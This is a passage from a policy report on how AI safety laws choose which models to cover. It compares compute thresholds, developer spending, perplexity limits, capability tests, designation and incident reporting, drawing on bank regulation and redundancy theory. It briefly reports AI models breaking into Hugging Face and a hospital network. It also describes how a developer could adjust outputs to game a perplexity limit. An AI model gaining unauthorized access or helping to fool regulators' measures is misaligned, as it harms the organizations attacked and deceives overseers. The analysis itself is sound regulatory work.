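The most detailed proposal for planned differences comes from bank regulation. *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (Romano, 2014) proposes keeping the Basel accords but letting countries depart from them. A country would submit its proposed departure for peer review. If the reviewers approved it, the country could use its own rule while they monitored the effect on global systemic risk, the danger that trouble in the financial system will damage the wider economy.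 The reviewers would disallow the departure if they found that it increased that risk.

Romano, a law professor at Yale, expects two benefits. Banks in different countries would be less likely to follow the same mistaken strategy, and regulators would find out which rules work best in which circumstances.

The case for the plan depends on one interpretation of the 2008 crisis. In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, Romano (2019) argues that Basel's low risk weights led banks in many countries to buy American mortgage securities, which spread a problem that might have stayed mostly in the United States. On average, banks held more of these securities, and in greater concentration, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, which did not follow Basel's capital rules. In January 2007, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of a kind of short-term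 dollar debt that often funded such securities, and banks from outside the United States sponsored $412 billion of it.

The comparison with insurers and funds is useful because so few large banking systems were outside the accord. But banks also created and sold mortgage securities, so they would have held more of them whatever the capital rules, as Erel and colleagues found for American banks. Romano accepts that banks may copy one another without help from regulators. A manager who loses money along with everyone else is harder to blame, and a government is more likely to rescue many banks than one. On this account, the common rule made matters worse by steering all the banks toward the same assets.

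Romano doesn't object to every common rule. A simple leverage ratio gives banks no reason to prefer mortgage securities to other assets, so it is less likely to push them all into the same investment. Regulators can also cooperate without having the same rules. Securities regulators have never harmonized theirs, but they work together across borders under many formal agreements.

### Objections to Romano's plan

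The reviewers would have to judge whether a departure increases systemic risk, and Romano's later work gives strong reasons to doubt that they could. Romano cites a survey that found ten definitions of systemic risk and 31 ways to measure it, and argues that no single measure would remain the best for long. A dangerous departure might also look safe for years. Subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, performed as expected from 1998 to 2006, so reviewers would have had little reason to intervene during those years.

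Countries may also ask for the wrong departures from shared rules. Romano describes how influential governments shaped Basel's definition of capital to suit their own banks. Japanese banks could count certain future tax savings as capital, American banks could count rights to collect mortgage payments, and French and German banks could count stakes in other financial companies. Such governments might mostly propose looser rules and approve one another's proposals in return. The American exemption that covered Silicon Valley Bank was one such looser rule.

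Departures could also weaken cooperation. *Basel Endgame*, a July 2025 commentary by Kress and co-authors, suggests that the American decision on whether to implement Basel's standards could help determine whether international cooperation on bank regulation survives. Romano's peer review is meant to keep departures inside the system, but that only works if large countries accept having a departure refused.

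Regulators could also make banks more diverse without adopting different rules. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) criticize Basel III for ignoring how similar the largest banks have become. A single international rule could address that by rewarding banks for holding different assets from each other, as Beale and colleagues proposed.

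An AI version of Romano's plan would avoid part of the measurement problem. If a state departs from a common threshold only by adding models, its law will still cover every dangerous model that the threshold covers, so reviewers could approve the change without estimating risk. They would need evidence only when a state wanted to remove models. The added models would still bring false alarms and extra work for officials, who might then pay less attention to each model.

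### Why several regulators may each do less

Landau's argument assumes that an agency works as hard when others share its task as it would alone. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) drops that assumption. In its mathematical model, a politician decides how many agencies handle a task, and each agency has its own policy preferences and chooses how hard to work. Extra agencies can help the politician if none of them shares the politician's aims. They help less if even one agency has aims fairly close to the politician's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one, because each can leave the work to the others.

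In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard studies several legislators who oversee the same agency. Each pays for its own investigations, but all of them learn the findings, so together they may investigate too little. AI regulators could face the same problem. If the EU tells California that a model can hack, Californians are safer, but California also has less reason to test the next model itself.

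A standard puzzle in game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose each regulator values a model's test results at b = 10, and a proper evaluation costs c = 4. One regulator on its own will always pay for the evaluation. If n identical regulators share all results and decide separately, each will sometimes hold back in the hope that another will pay. When they all follow the same strategy, the probability that nobody tests the model is

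P(no test) = (c / b)^(n / (n − 1))

When several regulators can test the same model, each may leave the work to the others. Suppose one test is enough for all of them, and testing costs a regulator 40 percent of what the result is worth to it. If the regulators decide independently and all follow the same equilibrium strategy, the chance that none of them tests the model is 0.4², or 16 percent, with two regulators and 0.4^1.5, or about 25 percent, with three. They can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance who will test which model.

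These results come from theoretical models, and real officials have other motives. An attorney general who finds something that other states missed gets the credit, and after the Hugging Face breach, 15 states joined in demanding answers from OpenAI. Officials are more likely to shirk work that brings no publicity, such as reading a developer's safety framework closely.

### Sagan's warning about extra safeguards

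After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) illustrates the reasons with engineering examples.

Extra safeguards may all fail from the same cause. The DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines as backups for one another, but they ran through the same part of the fuselage, and a single accident destroyed them all. Similarly, AI regulators who all rely on one company's figure for training compute could all be misled by the same error.

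People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that nobody noticed the mistake partly because there were so many reviewers.

Finally, people may take more risks because they feel protected, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. A developer might release a more dangerous model because several governments have looked at it. A legislature might also set a high threshold because it expects the EU to regulate the models below it.

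A new safeguard can even cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) gives the example of a second aircraft engine, which protects passengers if the first one stops but could also catch fire and destroy the plane. At a nuclear site, a new guard might secretly work for terrorists. AI regulators could leak dangerous information, such as a detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital network. If ten regulators each have a copy, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 percent. Regulators can reduce this danger by sharing the technical details with only a few people, while still sharing their conclusions widely.

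Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's warnings in a computer simulation. As managers hired more guards, security rose at first, then fell before reaching its target because some of the new guards were infiltrators. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Excessive confidence did no harm by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. The result depends partly on the assumption that managers hired more guards without increasing their capacity to supervise them.

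According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman argued that Sagan's article overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Similarly, a regulator with few staff and no power over a model can't replace one with enough staff and that power.

### One global regulator or many?

Cihon and colleagues compared a single global AI institution with a collection of separate ones, drawing on the history of trade, climate and other treaties. A central body could save money, prevent contradictory policies and make it easier for poor countries and civil society groups to take part. But it would take a long time to set up and might then be hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a tariff cut. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months.

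A central body would also give lobbyists a single target. But powerful companies can afford to lobby many institutions at once, while small groups can't attend every meeting.

Cihon and colleagues note that a decentralized system would fail in the same way as a central one only if all its institutions failed at the same time. They count this as an advantage of decentralization, but the advantage is much weaker if the institutions have copied one another.

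They concluded that good design matters more than the number of institutions, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. They recommended monitoring whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps. Their evidence concerns institutions in general, because they wrote before any AI law had a compute threshold.

### Do AI regulators meet the conditions?

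*Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, an article on American law, concludes that overlapping enforcers can make up for one another's errors if they are diverse and the arrangement suits the field. For AI scope rules, this means that the authorities must use different metrics or exercise independent judgment, each must have the power to act, they must share their findings, and someone must compare the results.

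| Condition | EU | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different metric or judgment | Partly: a lower number, and power to designate smaller models on other evidence | No: identical scope rules | Hardly: the same number, with extra criteria that only remove models |
| Power to act | Yes for models on the EU market, unclear for unreleased ones | Only above 10^26 under the frontier laws, though consumer protection laws reach further | Limited: fines suspended until at least January 2027 |
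| Shared findings | No known routine exchange of incident reports with the others | Attorneys general cooperate on investigations, but California keeps incident reports out of public records | No known routine exchange of incident reports with the others |
| Comparison of results | None known | California reviews other thresholds, but not which models they miss | None known |

Most of the benefit of having different rules comes from the EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold, because it lets officials act on other evidence. That power does little good if officials never use it. The three American states currently cover the same models, so none of them catches a model that the others miss. Illinois's audits may uncover problems that the other two states' reports leave out, but only in those models.

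The authorities are also less independent than their laws suggest, because they all rely mainly on developers' own compute figures. If a company trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations but mistakenly reports 9×10^25, the three states and South Korea will all miss it. The EU will still cover it, because even the mistaken figure is far above 10^25. A company that reports 9×10^24 instead of 1.2×10^25 would escape automatic coverage everywhere.

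A capability test would help with such errors only if regulators didn't all use the same evaluator. Suppose California and the EU each added a hacking test and hired the same company to run it, and that company tested models without the software tools real attackers use. Both would clear the same dangerous model, even though neither was relying on compute. Hiring separate evaluators might not be enough, since they could make the same mistakes independently, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

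The EU and California also drew on some of the same experts. If two governments ask the same expert whether small models are dangerous, neither can treat the other's conclusion as independent evidence.

### Differences that nobody planned

Rules often differ because nobody coordinated them. Doran found that redundancy in American government usually comes from the way Congress divides its work among committees, not from a decision that a spare programme would be useful. By 2011 the federal government had 82 programmes to improve teacher quality, and more than a dozen agencies shared responsibility for food safety. The government may learn no more from 82 programmes than from one unless someone compares their results.

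Uncoordinated rules can also work against each other. Cihon and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to use them because they don't damage the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty was making climate change worse. Countries took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to reduce their use.

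The differences in how AI laws count compute and define incidents are mostly unplanned too. One law might happen to cover a model that the others miss. But developers have to do extra work to follow them all, and regulators learn little from the differences because they can't easily compare the results.

A planned difference would be much more informative. If two regulators counted compute and defined incidents the same way, but one used a compute threshold and the other a capability test, differences in which dangerous models they covered would come mostly from the scope rules. New York's original rule on distilled models came close to this. It had a clear purpose and would have applied alongside California's compute threshold, so officials could have checked whether the additional models it covered were dangerous. The legislature removed it before the law took effect, so there will be no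 results to compare.

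## Which rules would reduce shared misses and still work across borders?

California's legislature may soon choose a new scope rule. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) announces AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). If New York and Illinois copy California's next scope rule as they copied SB 53's, all three states will miss the same models.

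Four criteria help compare the options: how many misses a rule would remove, how many false alarms it would add, whether a developer can tell before training if it applies, and whether its errors differ from those of a compute threshold. A rule that makes the same errors as a compute threshold adds little to existing laws.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) sorted thresholds by what they measure: the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities or its effect on the public. It advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit the law's purpose. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups could exempt small businesses, while those who want to prevent misuse could test for the abilities people might misuse. The report also warned against using compute alone, but three months later SB 53 defined a frontier model by compute alone.

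The same report raised the problem of companies deciding for themselves whether a law covers them, which had led to widespread "null compliance" under an earlier New York rule on AI. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, but they can check a developer's training compute only if somebody monitors its chips.

The five hypothetical models from the earlier example show what each design would change. A, B and C are dangerous and took 3×10^26, 5×10^25 and 6×10^24 operations to train. D and E are harmless and took 2×10^26 and 2×10^25. A threshold of 10^26 covers only A and D.

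### A lower common threshold

A federal bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress in October 2026 would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

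In the example, this threshold also covers B, but it adds a false alarm, E, and still misses C. By Epoch AI's count, it would have raised the number of real models covered in May 2026 from three to about 18. It would probably also cover many of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies over time. At 2024 chip prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $1.75 million by 2028, which many start-ups could afford. EconoTimes reports that Sacks also argues rich companies can absorb the cost of safeguards more easily, so the rule might help Anthropic against smaller rivals.

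Exempting small developers would answer most of this objection, though Sacks's reported remarks don't discuss an exemption. If the bill's duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as SB 53's heavier duties do, a start-up could pass 10^25 without any new obligations. But the exemption would also cover small developers that build dangerous models, so if a start-up had trained B, the law would miss it again.

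The extra burden would be smaller for companies that sell in Europe, because the EU's 10^25 threshold already covers the same models. American and European regulators would then both miss models below 10^25, except any that the EU designated individually.

A federal threshold could also spread to California through the yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which favours alignment with federal law.

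### Thresholds that move

Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at one-tenth of that run's compute. If A is the largest run, the threshold is 3×10^25. This covers A, B and D and leaves out E, which is a better result than either fixed threshold gives.

The advantage disappears as training runs grow. If the largest run quadruples in a year, the threshold rises to 1.2×10^26 and no longer covers B. After another year of the same growth, it reaches 4.8×10^26, above the compute used for any of the five models. A and B are as dangerous as before, but they are now exempt because a competitor trained a larger model. Regulators would also need that competitor to disclose its compute to know where the threshold was.

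A threshold that is lowered on a published schedule does the reverse. If it starts at 10^26 and falls threefold a year, it covers B after one year, E after two and C after three. Developers can see the schedule before they train. However, the schedule depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold will soon be far too high.

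*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that neither raising the threshold nor leaving it fixed is satisfactory. If governments raise it as frontier models use more compute, they regulate only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, much of the industry eventually comes under government oversight. Ball thought the evidence of harm was too limited to justify that, but he wrote before the incidents of 2026.

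California's review process favours a rising threshold. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* asks officials to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" rather than on models that could cause a catastrophe. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public comments on the definitions, so the comments came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

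The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, would have made revision easier by letting a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, but the old definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted. The bill also required that a model cost more than $100 million in compute, which bought about 1.4×10^26 operations at 2024 prices. If prices had halved, the same amount would have bought twice as many operations, so the bill would have covered fewer models even if no one had revised it.

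Another California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, selects companies by their position relative to others. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it targets the five fastest-moving AI labs. It would cap the share of computing power they can devote to AI that develops better AI, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Such a rule always covers some lab at the frontier, but it leaves out the sixth lab even if that lab's models are just as dangerous. Officials would also need to measure which labs are moving fastest, and if they used training compute, they would bring back its errors.

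### Rules based on the developer

Ball pointed out in a 2024 essay that compute is a cost, so companies try to use less of it even when no law encourages them to. Most companies want to grow, so a threshold based on company size is harder to avoid. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. A company's total spending on AI research and development could decide whether the law applied.

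Suppose a large company trained A, B and D, and two small companies trained the other two models, C and E. A spending rule would cover A, B and D, which removes one miss compared with the 10^26 threshold and adds no false alarms. It would also cover every Claude model, however little compute Anthropic used. A company knows its budget before it starts training, and auditors have long experience of checking spending, whereas nobody independently verifies compute under the present laws.

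The spending rule still misses C, and so does the compute threshold, because a company with little money can't afford much compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* made this objection more broadly, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. It also warned that ordinary measures of company size could cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test of AI spending avoids that problem, because a carmaker trying out a chatbot wouldn't spend enough to qualify.

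The proposed California ballot initiative *AI Worker Protection* would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies," according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). To meet that definition, a company must do most of its frontier research in California or have at least 100 people there working on frontier AI, and must also meet a test of scale. A foreign developer with no staff in California would fall outside the definition even if millions of Californians used its models. If every state adopted the same text under its own name, each would cover a different set of local companies, but all would miss the foreign developer.

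### Capability tests, designation and incident reports

The capability test in the example misses only A, so its errors differ most from those of a compute threshold. Its main drawback is that it can be used only after a model has been trained.

Someone also has to test models below the threshold. According to the California Assembly, a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to set capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded one. That duty applied only to developers the bill already covered, so it would not have revealed C. A regulator could test a random sample instead. If developers released 200 models a year below the threshold and five were dangerous, testing 40 would catch one on average. Tips from users and researchers could make the search more efficient.

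Official designation, which the EU already has, lets a regulator act on such tips, even about a model as small as C. False alarms should be few because officials look at each case. But developers can't know in advance whether their model will be designated, and officials never hear about some models.

A duty to report incidents, with no compute condition, would apply to every developer but require nothing until something goes wrong, so it would put almost no burden on the developers of D and E. The duty can't prevent the first incident, but regulators may learn enough from a near miss to prevent a disaster. A suitable trigger would be a model's unauthorized access to another organization's computers, which would have covered the July breach.

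The California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, already asks officials to study whether companies should report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. To cover a similar breach by a small developer, the legislature would also have to remove the compute condition.

The June 2025 report recommended starting with a narrow definition, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and reviewing it regularly to widen it. SB 53 followed the advice to start narrow. The report also recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and noted that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with reactions to vaccines. Small AI developers might likewise fail to report an incident, or might never notice it.

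### What California's advisers recommended in November

Beyond incident reporting, California's November 2026 report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the governor's summary. The summary gives no compute or revenue threshold for the baseline standards. The September order's question about on-site audits covered only large frontier developers.

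A rule covering "all AI companies", taken literally, would cover all five models. It would miss none, but D and E would be false alarms, along with thousands of other harmless models. That could be workable if the baseline duties were light, but officials would still have to decide whom to inspect first. If California, New York and Illinois all started with the developers that had the most compute, they could overlook the same small developers even though none of their laws mentioned compute.

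Newsom also asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or use it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

*Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published eight days before the state's report, says the early choice of which companies to cover will shape for years how California manages risk. It calls SB 53 a first step and predicts further legislation.

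Legislators elsewhere should give agreement among the 2025 report and the two from November 2026 less weight than agreement among three independent opinions, because some of the same people worked on them. That overlap doesn't make the advice wrong. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the 2025 report and *Trust but Verify*, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 report and helped write *Trust but Verify*. Gillian Hadfield reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and then advised the state on its November report. Some contributors have also since joined companies that the rules would affect. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, is at OpenAI.

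### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI has proposed replacing compute with a measure of the trained model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in November that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). At Pachocki's suggestion, they proposed measuring this with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

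To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 1 / (0.0625)^(1/2), or 4, the same as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely options.

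Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures what training achieved rather than how many operations it took. If B's developer used better data and algorithms to match A's pretraining with a sixth of the compute, a perplexity limit could cover both models. Developers can also roughly forecast perplexity from smaller training runs, so they would have some warning before a full run that the model might cross the limit.

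In December Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 illustrate the first point because they have similar pretraining losses but very different abilities.

Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. To make the model look weaker, its developer could adjust the output to give those tokens only 0.25 and spread the other 0.25 over many unlikely ones, which would double perplexity to 4. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, so if it always picks the most likely one, it would write the same text. Regulators could forbid that adjustment, but developers might find others that are harder to detect.

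If every government adopted perplexity, they would share a new blind spot. If C learned to hack through reinforcement learning, its perplexity might be no better than a harmless model's, in which case every regulator would miss it. Regulators would also need a common set of secret test texts, and if those texts leaked into one developer's training data, that developer's results would mislead them all.

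The same is true of better metrics. If every jurisdiction replaced its compute threshold with the capability test from the example, they would all miss only A, instead of both B and C. That would be an improvement, but no jurisdiction's law would catch A.

### The designs compared

The table uses the same assumptions as before: a large company trained A, B and D, B's ability comes from efficient pretraining, and C's comes from reinforcement learning.

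| Rule | Dangerous models covered | False alarms | Can developers tell before training? | Do its errors differ from a compute threshold's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 threshold | A | D | Yes | No |
| 10^25 threshold | A, B | D, E | Yes | No |
| One-tenth of the largest run | A and B at first, neither after two years | D, until the second year | Only if regulators fix the figure in advance | No |
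| Threshold that falls threefold a year | A, then B after one year and C after three | D, then E after two years | Yes | No |
| Developer's AI spending | A, B | D | Yes | Partly |
| Perplexity limit | A, B | D | Roughly | Partly |
| Capability test | B, C | None | No | Yes |
| Official designation | Those that officials learn about | Probably few | No | Yes, if officials use other evidence |
| Incident duty for all developers | Those that cause an incident | Few | Yes, but not whether an incident will occur | Yes |
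| Standards for all AI companies | A, B, C | D, E | Yes | Yes, because all its errors are false alarms |

Rules that developers can apply before training mostly produce errors similar to those of a compute threshold, unless they cover everyone. Tests of the model or its behaviour produce different errors but come later. A law designed to provide both early warning and different errors therefore has to combine more than one kind of rule.

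### A combined design

Basel III kept a common framework for banks and added a second measure with different weaknesses. An AI arrangement could go further by giving each jurisdiction a different second measure. The proposal below is this report's own combination of the designs above, and nobody has tested it.

1. All members define models, developers and incidents in the same way and count training compute by the same method.
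2. Every member covers at least the models above an agreed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, and may set a lower one.
3. Each member adds a second trigger that differs from the others' and is enough by itself to bring a model under its law.
4. Members review their rules in different years and publish the evidence behind any change.
5. A member that designates a model below the common threshold must promptly notify the others, who then decide whether to act.

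Lawmakers could start from the present laws. The EU could keep its power to designate models. California could use AI spending as a criterion, New York could restore its rule on distilled models, and Illinois could use capability tests, since it will already have auditors. South Korea would have to let at least one of its extra criteria be enough on its own.

In the example, the common threshold covers A and Illinois's capability test covers B and C, with D as the only false alarm. The result would have been the same if all the members had adopted the capability test as their second trigger, because the common threshold catches the one model that test misses. Different second triggers help only when each misses some models below the threshold, as real triggers would.

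Suppose developers build 100 dangerous models, and 60 are above the common threshold. Each second trigger catches 40 percent of the other 40, or 16. If three members all use the same trigger, they catch 76 of the 100 models between them. If they use three different triggers with independent errors, the number they catch is

60 + 40 × (1 − 0.6³) = 91

Full independence is unlikely because some models come from developers nobody has heard of. If ten of the 40 can't be caught by any trigger, and each trigger still catches 16 of the other 30, the total falls to 87.

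Without the duty to notify, each member would still know about only 76 dangerous models, the same number as if they had all copied one trigger. A notice should state the model, the trigger it met and how serious the danger appears. Members would also need the legal power to act on a notice, and would have to limit who sees the technical details.

Staggered reviews limit how outdated the newest threshold can be. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, and three members all review their thresholds in the same year, every three years, then even the newest threshold will be up to 27-fold out of date before the next review. With one member reviewing each year, it is never more than threefold out of date. The next reviewer can also use the evidence published with earlier reviews, rather than just copying a number.

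### What the combination would cost

Different triggers produce more false alarms than a shared one. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless models below the common threshold and each trigger wrongly covers 2 percent of them. One shared trigger would cover 20 of these models, and three independent triggers would together cover about 59. The three triggers would therefore add about 39 false alarms while also covering about 15 additional dangerous models.

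If each false alarm led to $2 million of safety duties, the 39 extra false alarms would cost $78 million, or about $5 million for each additional dangerous model caught. If the second trigger at first required only a $100,000 evaluation, those false alarms would cost $3.9 million, or about $250,000 for each additional dangerous model caught. These prices are invented, but they show why a second trigger should require an evaluation before the full duties.

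Developers would also lose some certainty. A company could still calculate its compute once for all members, but it couldn't rule out a later designation or a bad test result. A start-up might find it harder to raise money if investors feared that one member could impose expensive duties after training. Members could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their tests' pass marks and setting a deadline for each decision.

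Officials would also have to do more. A small government might not be able to run capability tests, so it would need a simpler trigger, such as the number of users, and would depend on other members for technical evidence. Members might also leave the work to one another, so they would have to agree who takes the lead on each notice. Companies could lobby a member to choose a trigger that meets the terms of the agreement but hardly ever applies.

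The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have barred American states from adding second triggers for transparency, audit and reporting duties, but the revised bill's floor preemption might allow them. Congress could then set the common definitions, counting method and minimum coverage, and let each state decide which other models to cover.
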